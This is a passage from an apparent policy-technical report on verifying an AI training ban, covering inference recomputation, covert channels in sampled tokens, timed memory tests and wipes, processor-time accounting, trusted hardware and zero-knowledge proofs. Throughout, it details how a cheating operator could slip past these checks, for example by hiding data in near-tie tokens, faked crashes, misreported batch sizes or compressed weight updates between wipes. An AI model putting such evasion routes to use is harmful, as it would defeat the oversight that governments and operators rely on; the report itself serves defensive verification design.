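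More recent work has lowered the figure somewhat. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026) adds up the evidence after every response. Its test quickly caught attackers who picked tokens without regard to the seed. Some attackers who took the seed into account went undetected for 250 responses, but they could hide at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. That is perhaps 0.1 to 0.3% of the possible information, still at least ten times the threshold. A verifier who checked 30,000 responses might catch slower leaks than a test of 250 can.

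| Method | Tested on | What a cheater could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tokens under a shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | Models with 8 to 30 billion weights | Near ties, in less than 2% of tokens |
| Estimating the normal noise (Rinberg and colleagues) | Models with 3 to 30 billion weights | Up to 0.5% of the possible information |
| Adding up evidence over time (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*) | Four models | A few hundredths of a bit per token, over 250 responses |
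| Exact repetition (Cankaya) | Various models on Nvidia chips | In principle nothing, if the logs are complete and the seeds fixed |

Only exact repetition comes near 0.01%. If honest answers always match, a single mismatch is meaningful again, and 30,000 checks without a mismatch give the formula's bound. Cankaya's results make this plausible for ordinary inference, but he used rented machines under controlled conditions. His imitation program covers only Nvidia chips and a small model of a simpler type than most frontier models, although larger models of the frontier type also gave repeatable results on real chips. A commercial service that constantly moves requests between thousands of chips would have to log every move correctly for months, while its owner might be looking for gaps in the log.

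### Showing a model to a rival

The verifier needs a model's weights to rerun it, and these are among the most valuable secrets an AI company has. No government would willingly give them to a rival. Most leading models are not openly published, but when the declared model is, the verifier can download it and only the customers' questions need protection.

The main proposal is the sealed room, which keeps the weights inside the prover's building. But a machine belonging to the rival state would still hold a copy while it worked, so the prover would presumably insist on destroying it when the agreement ended.

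The room is also far from ready. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure. According to the Amodo progress report that Lucid Computing cites, the security of recomputation servers is also "not on track", and attempts to break the recomputation itself have not started. Cankaya's fallback, if it becomes practical, is to use mathematical proofs that would reveal nothing about the model.

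The prover could also divide the model into a private part and a part it is willing to share. For example, it might keep the first and last layers private, hand over the middle ones, and record the values that entered and left them. The verifier would then recompute the middle layers on its own machines. This would show that the shared layers had done the declared work, but not that the private layers had chosen the declared tokens, so a cheater could still hide data in the answers. Even the shared layers might be worth stealing. This idea seems much less developed than the sealed room, and the prover would probably still need some protected place to check the private part.

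Customers' data also needs protection, and even hashes can reveal it. Nobody can reverse a hash, but a verifier can guess a text, hash it and check for a match. If each hash covered a single token in standard formatting, the verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip could guess a sensible sequence of up to about six tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or computing one hash for every 100 packets.

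The prover also has to keep its customers' conversations for as long as the agreement requires. Many companies keep such records anyway, but some customers pay for a service that deletes them, and retention laws differ between countries. A year of stored conversations would be attractive to thieves who have nothing to do with the treaty.

### Fault or fraud

Even exact repetition will sometimes fail, because chips break and disks lose data. The verifier can tolerate a few such failures if it checks more records. If one check in the sample fails for an unknown reason, the verifier needs about 47,000 checks instead of 30,000 to support the same 0.01% bound on false records. It can't overlook many more failures, because that bound allows only three in 30,000.

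When a method accepts some noise, constant checking makes false alarms add up. A test with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, run 1,000 times a day, will raise about one a day on average. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* solves this with a running score whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below an agreed limit, however long the checks continue. The two governments could set that limit in the treaty, but they would still have to agree on what counts as normal noise, and the prover would want a broad definition.

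After a mismatch, the first step would be to compare the machines in the room. If they disagree, one of them is at fault. If they all agree and only the record differs, the error came from the prover's chips, logs or conduct. Exact repetition lets the verifier test other explanations. For example, if an answer doesn't fit the logged batch of 32 requests but exactly fits a batch of 33, either the log is wrong or the chip processed an undeclared request.

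The verifier could next ask for a rerun on the chip that produced the answer. A defective chip will often fail again, and the prover can replace it and hand it over for examination. Errors that move from chip to chip but always affect the same few customers would be much more suspicious. The parties should also treat missing text as a mismatch, or a cheater would discard the records it didn't want checked.

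Ordinary crashes matter much less. A cheater could fake a breakdown and encode a message in the exact point where an answer stops. Based on the failure rate Meta reported from training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day in a data center with 200,000 chips. If each one hid 13 bits, the total would be around 160 bytes a day. A verifier can accept that many crashes, as long as it counts them and notices any sudden increase.

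Some disputes would be about judgment instead of arithmetic. Cankaya would like AI programs inside the sealed room to read the samples and decide whether the work was permitted. A commenter on the draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objected that such programs would flag so many innocent cases that a cheater could persuade the verifier to ignore the real ones. This objection is strong for rules about how people may use AI, but weaker for a ban on training, where the main task in the room is to establish whether a listed model produced the recorded answer.

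### What engineers still have to build

Much of the tapping equipment already exists. The German stock exchange uses dozens of programmable devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic, so that regulators can catch traders who hide what they do. Similar network cards protect classified networks in Germany and NATO. But these devices have a single owner whom everyone involved trusts, and a treaty tap would have no such owner.

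Nobody has yet shown the whole chain working on hardware. Cankaya and colleagues tested their design only in simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at a data center's edge often carries 100 gigabits per second. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It could consist of just one inference server, one tap and one checking server.

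Amodo Design is working on the component that would sit behind the tap and compute the hashes. Its engineers first have to decide whether to hash each whole packet, only its contents, or the complete message reassembled from many packets. Hashing whole packets keeps the device simple, but the prover would have to reproduce every byte of addressing information, which operators normally throw away. Cankaya estimates that keeping that information would roughly triple the storage needed. Hashing complete messages avoids this but requires a more complicated device, which both governments would find harder to inspect.

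Encryption could also prevent the verifier from reading the recorded traffic. A tap can record encrypted traffic, and the prover can supply the keys later, once they are out of use. But some secure modes on newer chips are meant to hide the keys even from the data center's owner, who then couldn't show the verifier what the traffic contained. The prover might have to switch these modes off, even though customers pay for them.

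Recording also relies on all traffic passing through the taps, so the machines need shielding against physical side channels such as radio signals and power lines. The progress report that Lucid Computing cites also rates the secure installation of taps as "not on track", but it finds significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation. Researchers can improve those algorithms in a few weeks on rented chips, while developing the shielding and secure taps requires buildings, guards and people paid to test the security by trying to break in.

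## Checking that memory and processors are full of declared work

Traffic caps and recordings fail if a cheater finds a way around the devices on the cables. Other checks test the machines themselves. Storing an undeclared model takes memory, and running it takes processor time. If declared data fill the memory, or declared requests use nearly all the processor time, little room is left for hidden work, even if some traffic escapes the taps. Clymer calls these checks proof of memory and proof of work.

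### Timed questions about memory

The basic test in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the machine a new seed.
2. The machine uses the seed to generate random-looking data and fills its memory with them.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer.
4. The verifier computes the correct answers from the same seed and compares them.

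A machine that kept an undeclared model would have no room for some of the data. If the verifier asked for a missing piece, the machine would have to regenerate it and answer late. The check works only if the data are slow to generate.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a prototype that makes deleted values slow to restore. The value at each memory location is a hash of the location's number and the values at several earlier locations. If each value depended only on the one before it, a cheater could delete every second value and restore any of them with one hash. The prototype therefore uses a branching pattern and stores only the values that would take many hashes to restore. The machine computes the easier values along the way and then overwrites them.

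Filling about 140 gigabytes with one large pattern would take roughly 2,000 hashes per stored value, or 61 hours at the speed Amodo Design measured. Most of that work goes into values that the machine doesn't keep. Dividing the memory into small chunks, each with its own pattern, makes filling it much faster.

The chunks must still be large enough to expose a cheater. The verifier allows one millisecond per answer, enough time for the tested processor to compute 40,900 hashes. Restoring a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, or 1.6 milliseconds. That is a small margin against a state that might have faster hashing hardware, but by Amodo Design's scaling rule, requiring 64 times as many hashes would only about double the work of filling the memory.

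A cheater could also store the missing data on another machine and fetch them when asked. Cankaya gives typical times for reading from different places:

| Where the answer comes from | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| The server's own memory | 0.1 microseconds |
| Another server's memory, over a fast network | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| A very fast disk | 3 to 6 microseconds |
| Recomputation in Amodo Design's test | At least 1,600 microseconds |

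A limit of one millisecond (1,000 microseconds) exposes recomputation but is too long to expose a fast link to another machine. In principle, a precise clock beside the server could expose the link too. Cankaya estimates that the link would add a delay about ten times the timing noise of a carefully tuned connection. But to his knowledge, nobody has used a timing device on a network to tell one server's memory from another's.

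Inspectors would have to disconnect the pod from everything except the verifier's own line during the test, or make the traffic limiter hold each packet back for several milliseconds. Disconnecting the pod is simpler. A traffic cap alone isn't enough, because each answer is only 32 bytes, which a 100 KB/s link carries in about a third of a millisecond.

Some of this already works on a single AI chip. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) stored 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and sent it questions that required hashing the data in an unpredictable order. When they moved the data to the server's ordinary memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a model with 72 billion weights on the same chip also pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

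Monfared and colleagues moved a very large block, though. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, a cheater who moved 1% of that block would free 0.6 gigabytes and add only 3.5 milliseconds. They didn't measure how often their test would miss a cheater or accuse an honest operator. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes a similar test for small devices. To deal with noise, the verifier first records normal answer times. If a later answer looks doubtful, the verifier asks more questions or longer ones to make any real difference clearer.

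### How small a gap matters

Clymer considers a rack of 100 chips, each with 192 gigabytes of fast memory, for a total of 19,200 gigabytes. An undeclared model of 1 gigabyte would occupy about 0.005% of that. To rule out a gap that small with 95% confidence, the verifier needs about 60,000 correct answers from random locations, by the rule of thumb for sampling records. At one millisecond per answer, this takes about a minute.

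Accounting for the rest of the rack is harder. A modern rack also has ordinary memory and disks, and Amodo Design puts its total capacity at about 500 terabytes. One gigabyte is 0.0002% of that, so the verifier would need 1.5 million answers. It would also need to know the rack's true capacity just as precisely, including memory in network switches and other small devices.

Some memory can't be tested because the machine needs it to run the test. Amodo Design first tried its method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a minimal operating system. It overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. The remaining 5% of memory is a thousand times the share Clymer targets, though 100 megabytes is too little for most useful models.

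Amodo Design expects to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped on a large AI server. If that applies to each tray of a GB200 rack, which has 18 trays of four chips, up to 18 gigabytes of the rack's memory could stay unwiped, enough for six of the 3-gigabyte model parts in Clymer's scenario. Engineers would have to reduce the unwiped memory or show that a cheater can't use it.

### Wiping a rack

The same test can verify a memory wipe. The machine overwrites everything, including the model it was serving, and the verifier questions it to confirm that none of the old data survived. All parts of the pod must be full at the same time, or a cheater could move data from one disk or tray to another during the wipe.

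A traffic cap can't stop a pod from training alone, but wipes would help. Every wipe would destroy the pod's progress unless the operator had first sent the new weights out through the capped cable, and the operator would then have to bring them back the same way.

Clymer wants a wipe every few minutes, but Amodo Design estimates that filling the fast memory of one GB200 tray takes 43 minutes. It calculated this by scaling up hashing speeds measured on a server with H200 chips, rather than by timing a GB200 wipe. It also corrected its first results, which had left out part of the security requirement. Cankaya gives a similar estimate of tens of minutes for all the fast memory in a pod, but he cites Amodo Design's work, so his figure isn't independent confirmation.

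Disks are much slower to fill. Amodo Design filled a one-terabyte disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. After about 12 gigabytes, the speed fell to between 70 and 180 megabytes per second, and filling the whole disk took an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space could take more than 24 hours, unless its disks can be written in parallel. The easiest solution may be to remove the disks from the pod and keep stored files beyond the limiter.

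Even without disks, a wipe takes 43 minutes, so it can't be repeated every few minutes. The table shows how much computing time an honest operator would lose to less frequent wipes, and how much undeclared data could arrive between them.

| Time from one wipe to the next | Share of time lost | Arrives at 100 KB/s | Arrives at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 0.1 GB | 1 GB |
| 8 hours | 9% | 2.6 GB | 26 GB |
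| 24 hours | 3% | 8.4 GB | 84 GB |

With the tighter cap, a wipe every eight hours would keep a 3-gigabyte part from ever arriving complete, but it may not stop a cheater who is improving the approved model. The operator reloads that model through the fast channel after each wipe, so the cheater only has to send the differences. If the model is 100 gigabytes and the differences compress a hundredfold, they take up 1 gigabyte and arrive in under three hours, leaving more than four hours for writing rollouts. The differences may become harder to compress as training continues, but a verifier shouldn't count on that.

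Hourly wipes would stop this, but each wipe would have to be faster. The verifier could send random data over a fast cable instead of having the machine generate it. Amodo Design calculated that one 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours to fill a rack including its disks, and chose to generate the data on the machine. But without disks, a GB200 rack has only about 30 terabytes, which the same link could fill in ten minutes. Hourly wipes would then take up about 17% of the operator's computing time, and using several links at once could reduce that. The cheater also couldn't regenerate data made from a secret seed, so the slow hashing would be unnecessary.

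Inspectors could also cut the power, since fast memory loses its contents soon afterward. They would have to rule out hidden batteries and any storage that keeps data without power. A power cut does not rely on the owner's software, but restarting a rack takes time.

### Proof of memory while the model is running

A wipe interrupts service, but the verifier could also query a machine's memory while the machine serves customers. The approved model would fill part of the memory, customers' conversations another part, and random data the rest. The verifier would query all three parts.

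Random filler takes up memory that operators need when many customers arrive at once, because the machine stores working data for each conversation. Operators would have to overwrite some of the filler and generate it again later. The conversation data also changes constantly, so the verifier must work out what each memory location should contain at the moment of the check. Cankaya lists a general method for checking such varied data during normal operation as an open problem.

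The commenter who prompted Clymer to state his two conditions had suggested checking only that the registered weights are in each chip's memory. A small enough model would still leave room for training. For example, a 100-gigabyte model on a 192-gigabyte chip leaves 92 gigabytes, enough to train a smaller model or to store most of a second model of the same size. Filler would have to occupy that space.

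The commenter's version also requires running the verifier's code on the inspected machine, because only software running there can read the chip's memory directly. The owner could feed that code false readings, as with any monitoring software. Timed questions sent from outside avoid this problem. Copying the whole memory for later inspection would expose the owner's secrets and still rely on the machine to copy it accurately.

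*notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests that the two governments put the chips in a data center in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly set up each chip to run a known model. Both sides would then know which software the machines started with, but they would still have to worry about altered chips, and existing data centers couldn't be moved to Greenland at short notice.

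Clymer's 95% threshold also seems too loose if the verifier checks only memory. In his rack, 5% of the fast memory is 960 gigabytes, which could store nine copies of a 100-gigabyte model. A hidden model would have little room for working data, so it would handle fewer conversations at once and produce text more slowly, but it might still use more than 5% of the processor time. The verifier would need to fill far more than 95% of the memory, or measure the calculation separately.

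### Accounting for processor time

Proof of work measures how much computation the declared requests needed. The verifier reruns a sample of them and records how much processor time they take. It then estimates the total for all declared requests and compares this with the processor time the machines had available.

For example, 100 chips provide 2,400 chip-hours a day. Suppose the verifier estimates from the reruns that the declared requests needed 2,160 chip-hours, or 90% of the total. If that estimate could be off by a tenth in either direction, the true share could be anywhere from 81% to 99%, and the verifier couldn't tell whether the operator had met the 95% threshold.

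Rerunning more requests reduces only random error. It doesn't help if the prover's machines work more efficiently than the verifier thinks. A chip that handles many requests together spends less time on each, so a cheater could report small batches, run large ones and use the time saved for hidden work. Rounding differences in the answers sometimes reveal the true batch size. A cheater might also secretly develop faster software. If it needed 30% less time per request than the verifier's estimate, the declared requests would seem to fill all the claimed time while 30% of it went to hidden work. Exact recomputation limits this, because faster software often rounds differently.

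Repeated text can also make the verifier overcount declared work. Operators save the results of processing a long document to reuse them for later questions about it. A cheater could send itself many questions about one document, process the document once and claim the full processing time for every question. The verifier would have to identify such repeats and count the document's processing time only once.

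Idle time is a problem even when every measurement is perfect. Customers ask fewer questions at night, and operators keep spare chips ready for sudden demand. If machines doing only declared work are busy 80% of the time, 20% of their capacity is unexplained. The state in the earlier example, with 95,000 declared chips and 5,000 hidden ones, could then use the equivalent of 19,000 declared chips plus the hidden ones, or 24,000 in total. Training would run at about a quarter of full speed, instead of the tenth possible when checks account for 95% of declared capacity.

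An operator could reduce the gap by switching off unneeded pods where inspectors can see that the power is off, or by leaving less urgent work for quiet hours. Idle chips could also solve puzzles for the verifier. Monfared and colleagues tested puzzles in which an H100 multiplied matrices (large tables of numbers), the same operation that makes up most of the work in running an AI model. The verifier can check that *A* × *B* = *C* without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random list of numbers *x*, multiplies *B* by *x*, then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* × *x*. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five such checks take about 1/2,000 of the calculation needed to solve the puzzle.

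The puzzles use electricity and compete with customers' work. In a ten-minute test with a language model running, continuous puzzles slowed the model noticeably, while occasional memory questions barely affected its speed. An operator would therefore want to run puzzles only in idle periods. It would have to stop them quickly when demand rose, and the verifier would have to count unfinished ones fairly.

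A chip that is busy all day may still have spare capacity. When a model writes text one token at a time, the chip spends much of its time moving weights out of memory while its multiplying units sit idle. A cheater might use those units for hidden calculations that need little memory traffic. Monfared and colleagues found that different puzzles responded to different kinds of competing work, so counting chip-hours alone can miss some of that work. The verifier would have to account separately for multiplication, memory space and the speed at which data move between memory and the multiplying units.

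Clymer originally rated proof of work and proof of memory as probably practical within a year, though with many snags, and memory wipes as possibly impractical. In a later edit, he called proof of memory and recomputation "probably workable" and expected prototypes of some of the measures within months. He had also promised a follow-up on proof of work and memory, and Cankaya lists a forthcoming paper, *Computational accounting*, on filling a machine's memory with the verifier's data and querying it over the network. The prototypes from Amodo Design and Monfared and colleagues support Clymer's optimism about memory, at least on single machines, but they don't show that a verifier can account for 95% of the computation in a rack that is serving real customers.

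## The case for building the check into chips or into mathematical proofs

An inspector who measures a rack from outside must infer what its chips are doing from traffic, response times and estimates of processor time. Some researchers would rather produce the evidence where the computation happens. A chip, or a device attached to it, could record which program runs and sign the record. Alternatively, the operator could supply a mathematical proof that an answer came from the declared model, which the verifier could check without trusting any of the operator's machines. Either method could check compliance with more detailed rules than a traffic cap, and neither needs a sealed room of a rival's computers.

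### How a chip vouches for its program

Secure modes of the kind that TEE.fail broke belong to a class of technology that engineers call trusted execution environments. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, makes the case for them after a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. They typically work in five steps:

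1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running record. Changing any piece changes the final record.
3. The program runs in isolation, with its memory encrypted.
4. A distant party sends a fresh random number. The chip returns the record together with that number, signed with a key that the certificate covers. The number stops the operator from sending an old report again.
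5. The distant party compares the record with the one that the approved software should produce. Only then does it hand over its data, or the key that unlocks a model's weights.

A large model runs mostly on AI chips that the main processor's secure mode doesn't cover. The approved startup program therefore collects a signed report from each attached chip and adds it to its own report.

Under a treaty, the approved program might load only registered models, contain no code for training, and log the computing used by each request. It could also pass every question through a safety filter, which a byte counter could not check. The verifier would review the program and check the signatures without seeing any questions or model weights.

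Google, Microsoft and Tencent already rent out machines with secure modes, and Apple and WhatsApp use such machines to convince customers that nobody at the company can read their AI requests. A customer's app performs nearly the same check as a treaty inspector would. Gloria Z therefore hopes that governments could add requirements to equipment that companies already build for profit, instead of forcing them to install something new. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, argue that sellers could also export AI chips more widely if the hardware proved how buyers used them. Baker and colleagues also think secure modes may be highly applicable to international agreements.

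Commercial demand pays for only part of what a treaty needs, though. Customers worry about a dishonest cloud company, but few would pay extra for protection against a state that owns the data center. Gloria Z concedes this and describes several gaps.

The largest problem is that a signed report covers only one virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share its hardware with others. The operator could run anything in a second one beside it. In a data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, secretly using 1% of this capacity would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 116 days. To rule this out, the verifier would need the same evidence that it would get from external checks, such as timed memory questions and recomputation.

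The record can also be incomplete. If the hardware doesn't hash a setting that affects the program's behavior, an operator can change that behavior without changing the record. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system, it treated such omissions as a major source of weaknesses. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current secure modes are also typically unsuitable for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes.

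Finally, anyone who can issue the manufacturer's certificates can create a valid report for a chip that doesn't exist, so the two states would again have to trust a chip maker. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is hard to audit, and hopes that open chip designs will gradually solve it. Some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain security chips with open designs, but the factories that make them are still hard to inspect.

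### A lock beside the chip

A purpose-built device could remove the need to trust the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG. It combines a "guarantee processor", which checks what the AI chip is doing against agreed rules, with an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering.

Petrie and Aarne's most secure design, the interlock, puts the guarantee processor directly on the path that data take into and out of the AI chip, where it can inspect the data and hold them back. Even if the AI chip is faulty or sabotaged, it can exchange data with other machines only through the interlock. Petrie and Aarne think other companies could build this by modifying the network card, without the chip maker's help.

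If the two governments allowed a certain model another 10^23 operations of training, the guarantee processors on all the chips involved could send each other authenticated counts of their operations and stop forwarding data when the total reached the limit. A traffic limiter, which only counts bytes, can't enforce such a rule. The guarantee processor's software would also be replaceable, so negotiators could change the rules later. The processor would accept an update only if parties named in advance approved it, which could give each government a veto.

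How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the cheater is covert or open. Against a covert cheater, it only has to show inspectors that someone opened it. An open cheater wouldn't care about being detected, so the enclosure would have to permanently disable the AI chip before anyone could get past the lock.

In principle, the interlock meets both of Clymer's conditions, since a physical device imposes the rule and nobody has to trust the existing chip. But both governments have to trust the guarantee processor, a programmable device that reads everything passing through it. Few governments would let a rival's device read their models' data, though a rival's traffic limiter is tolerable because it doesn't need to read anything. Petrie and Aarne want an open design that outsiders can audit, but that doesn't prove the factory followed the design. The interlock fails the stricter standard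 in Cankaya's design, where both sides trust only parts as simple as a glass splitter.

Building the check into new chips would also take years. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Using a trend from Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. If the growth in computing slowed, as a treaty might intend, old chips would stay useful for longer.

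Adding the device to existing machines would be quicker. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centers planned for the rest of the decade. They also listed a trustworthy processor, a tamper-evident enclosure and automated checking of the rules as projects still to be done, so 2027 was a target for a major research effort rather than a forecast.

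### What a mathematical proof shows and hides

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For a treaty, the statement might be "I know a question, an answer and a set of weights that match these hashes, and the model with those weights turns the question into the answer." The hashes of the question and answer would come from a network tap, and the prover would register the hash of the weights in advance. A sabotaged chip couldn't help a cheater, because it couldn't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

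Most current systems still require the prover to publish the model's structure, such as its number of layers. Researchers have hidden the structure too, revealing only the approximate size, but they did this for a type of network used mainly on images.

When a model multiplies matrices, each entry in the result is a long sum. The central trick is a method called sumcheck, which tests such a sum without adding it up. For example, suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that their sum is 10.

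1. The prover arranges the numbers in two rows, 3 and 1 above 4 and 2, whose totals are 4 and 6. It sends the formula for a straight line through these totals, 4 + 2*X*, which gives 4 when *X* is 0 and 6 when *X* is 1.
2. The verifier checks that 4 + 6 = 10 and picks a random value for *X*, say 5. The line gives 14.
3. The prover extends each column to *X* = 5 in the same way. The first column goes from 3 to 4, so it reaches 8, and the second goes from 1 to 2, so it reaches 6. Since 8 + 6 = 14, the claim has survived, and two numbers remain instead of four.

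If the prover had claimed a sum of 11, it would have had to send a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, so they would almost certainly disagree at a value picked from an enormous range, and the next round would expose the cheat. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. After the last round, the verifier checks one value against the commitment. Further steps keep the numbers secret.

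Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that proofs use whole numbers of up to about 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Doing this for a single fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so one chip can handle it only by working through the layers one at a time. Proving such a step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it.

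### What a day of proofs would cost

Checking only a random sample of the inference reduces the computing needed for proofs. Cankaya bases an estimate on zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 10,760 proofs a day. If the verifier picked the samples at random and every proof was valid, it could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of that day's inference was false. The 100 proving chips would make up 0.05% of a data center with 200,000 chips. Reaching Clymer's threshold of 0.01% would take about 280 chips.

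Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights. Cankaya estimates, from models of up to that size, that proving time grows roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large would take twice as long. Xia and colleagues describe the computation needed to prove a matrix multiplication as proportional to the size of the matrix, so proving time may grow faster for very large models. The table extrapolates from the 803 seconds using both growth rates.

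| Model's weights | Daily bound with 100 chips (square root) | Daily bound with 100 chips (proportional) | Chips needed for 0.01% (square root) | Chips needed for 0.01% (proportional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 0.028% | 0.028% | 280 | 280 |
| 671 billion | 0.20% | 1.4% | 2,000 | 14,400 |
| 6 trillion | 0.60% | 12% | 6,000 | 129,000 |

For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the check would occupy between 1% and 7% of a 200,000-chip data center. The verifier could use fewer chips by running the check for longer. If the square-root rule held, 100 chips would bring the bound for that model below 0.01% over 30 days, but a cheater could train for that month before the check finished.

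These figures also hold only if honest answers always pass. zkLLM proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so its rounding differs from the real chips'. Some honest answers therefore won't match the proof, which leaves the same kind of covert channel as inexact recomputation. Cankaya's program that imitates the chips' rounding could in principle run inside a proof, but he calls this an open problem.

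Researchers disagree about how soon mathematical proofs will be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes full proofs for machine-learning models as apparently still infeasible and proposes a sampling method that takes less computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes rapid progress over two years and calls proofs that keep pace with frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

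In a blog post listed by Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable claims to have proved 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. That is 2,048 tokens in 39 seconds, about 20 times faster than zkLLM, with a model more than twice as large as zkLLM's. At that speed, 14 chips could reach the 0.01% threshold each day. But nobody has peer-reviewed the claim, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels the results as alpha. Attestable's system handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time and replaces the model's matrix multiplications with whole-number versions.

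### Proofs of a training run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a more ambitious check, which would prove that a declared training run followed its declared plan. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of one training step. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and taps hash the traffic between servers.

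An auditor later picks a step at random, and the developer reruns it from saved weights. The proof covers only randomly chosen entries of each matrix. If 1% of the entries were wrong, 4,605 random checks would almost certainly catch at least one. Each proof also includes a running count of operations, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the count passes an agreed limit.

This design addresses the rounding problem by checking the arithmetic the chips actually performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They contrast this with an earlier estimate that proving everything would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. The 2 to 10% excludes the proofs, which are needed only for sampled steps. They estimate that proving one complete step would keep 1,024 chips busy for about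 seven hours.

Nobody has demonstrated the proof-based check at scale, and the estimates are not measurements. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has yet proved the step that computes a full model's gradients in the chips' own arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. The target model has 405 billion. They call this the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, models built from many specialized parts, and traffic inside a server. Many of today's leading models depend on the first two.

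Even a finished version would do little to show that inference chips aren't secretly training models, because it covers only training runs that the developer declares. It would be more useful for the smaller training runs that the draft treaty permits, where it could spare developers from showing inspectors their code and data.

### Finer rules or an earlier start

The best argument for these methods is that they might outlast traffic caps and memory wipes, which work only while training requires large transfers of data. Clymer hopes the caps and wipes will work for about a year before developers find a way around them. A signed record or a proof tests which calculation took place, so better compression wouldn't defeat it. They could also support rules about which models may run and what people may use them for.

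In return, the parties would have to trust a manufacturer, wait for new hardware or depend on cryptography that is still new. The table gives the earliest dates the evidence supports.

| Method | What the parties must rely on | Usable in a hurry? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure modes in existing chips | The manufacturer's keys, and guards against physical attacks | Within weeks or months, as extra evidence |
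| FlexHEG added to existing machines | A new processor that both sides accept | 2027 was the target, but key parts needed development |
| FlexHEG built into new chips | The same, plus the chip makers' cooperation | 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start |
| Proofs of sampled inference | Complete recording by taps, and a fast enough prover | Trials now with small models; probably years for the largest |
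| Proofs of training | Taps between servers, and 13 unsolved problems | A first deployable version in about three years, by its designers' estimate |

The estimate for secure modes assumes the chips already have them. Petrie and Aarne rank software and firmware changes as the fastest to deploy, but engineers would still have to write the approved program and let both sides review it.

Governments that need a check soon could start with recomputation and add proofs later. In Cankaya's design, the taps would send out the same hashes for both methods, so a verifier could begin by recomputing in the sealed room and demand proofs about old records once such proofs became practical. The treaty would have to require the prover to keep the original text and the model's weights until then.

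## How much computing could stay hidden

Taps, memory tests and proofs can only check machines the verifier knows about. Clymer's 95% threshold in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is therefore based on his assumption that a state might hide about 5% of its chips.

He compares this with military intelligence, writing that agencies have historically counted hidden assets such as tanks and warheads to within a median error of 15%. He expects chips to be easier to count than missiles. He gives no source for the 15%, and such a figure is hard to establish. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an article the CIA released in 1994, Smith admitted that his answers were vague and unconvincing whenever someone asked him how accurate the agencies' estimates were.

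Individual estimates can be off by far more than 15%. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads*, one American intelligence brief from the 1980s put China's arsenal at 150 to 160 warheads in the text and 360 in a table. A researcher writing for Good Authority, a political science site, found that since the 1960s, underestimates of other countries' nuclear progress have been ten times as common as overestimates.

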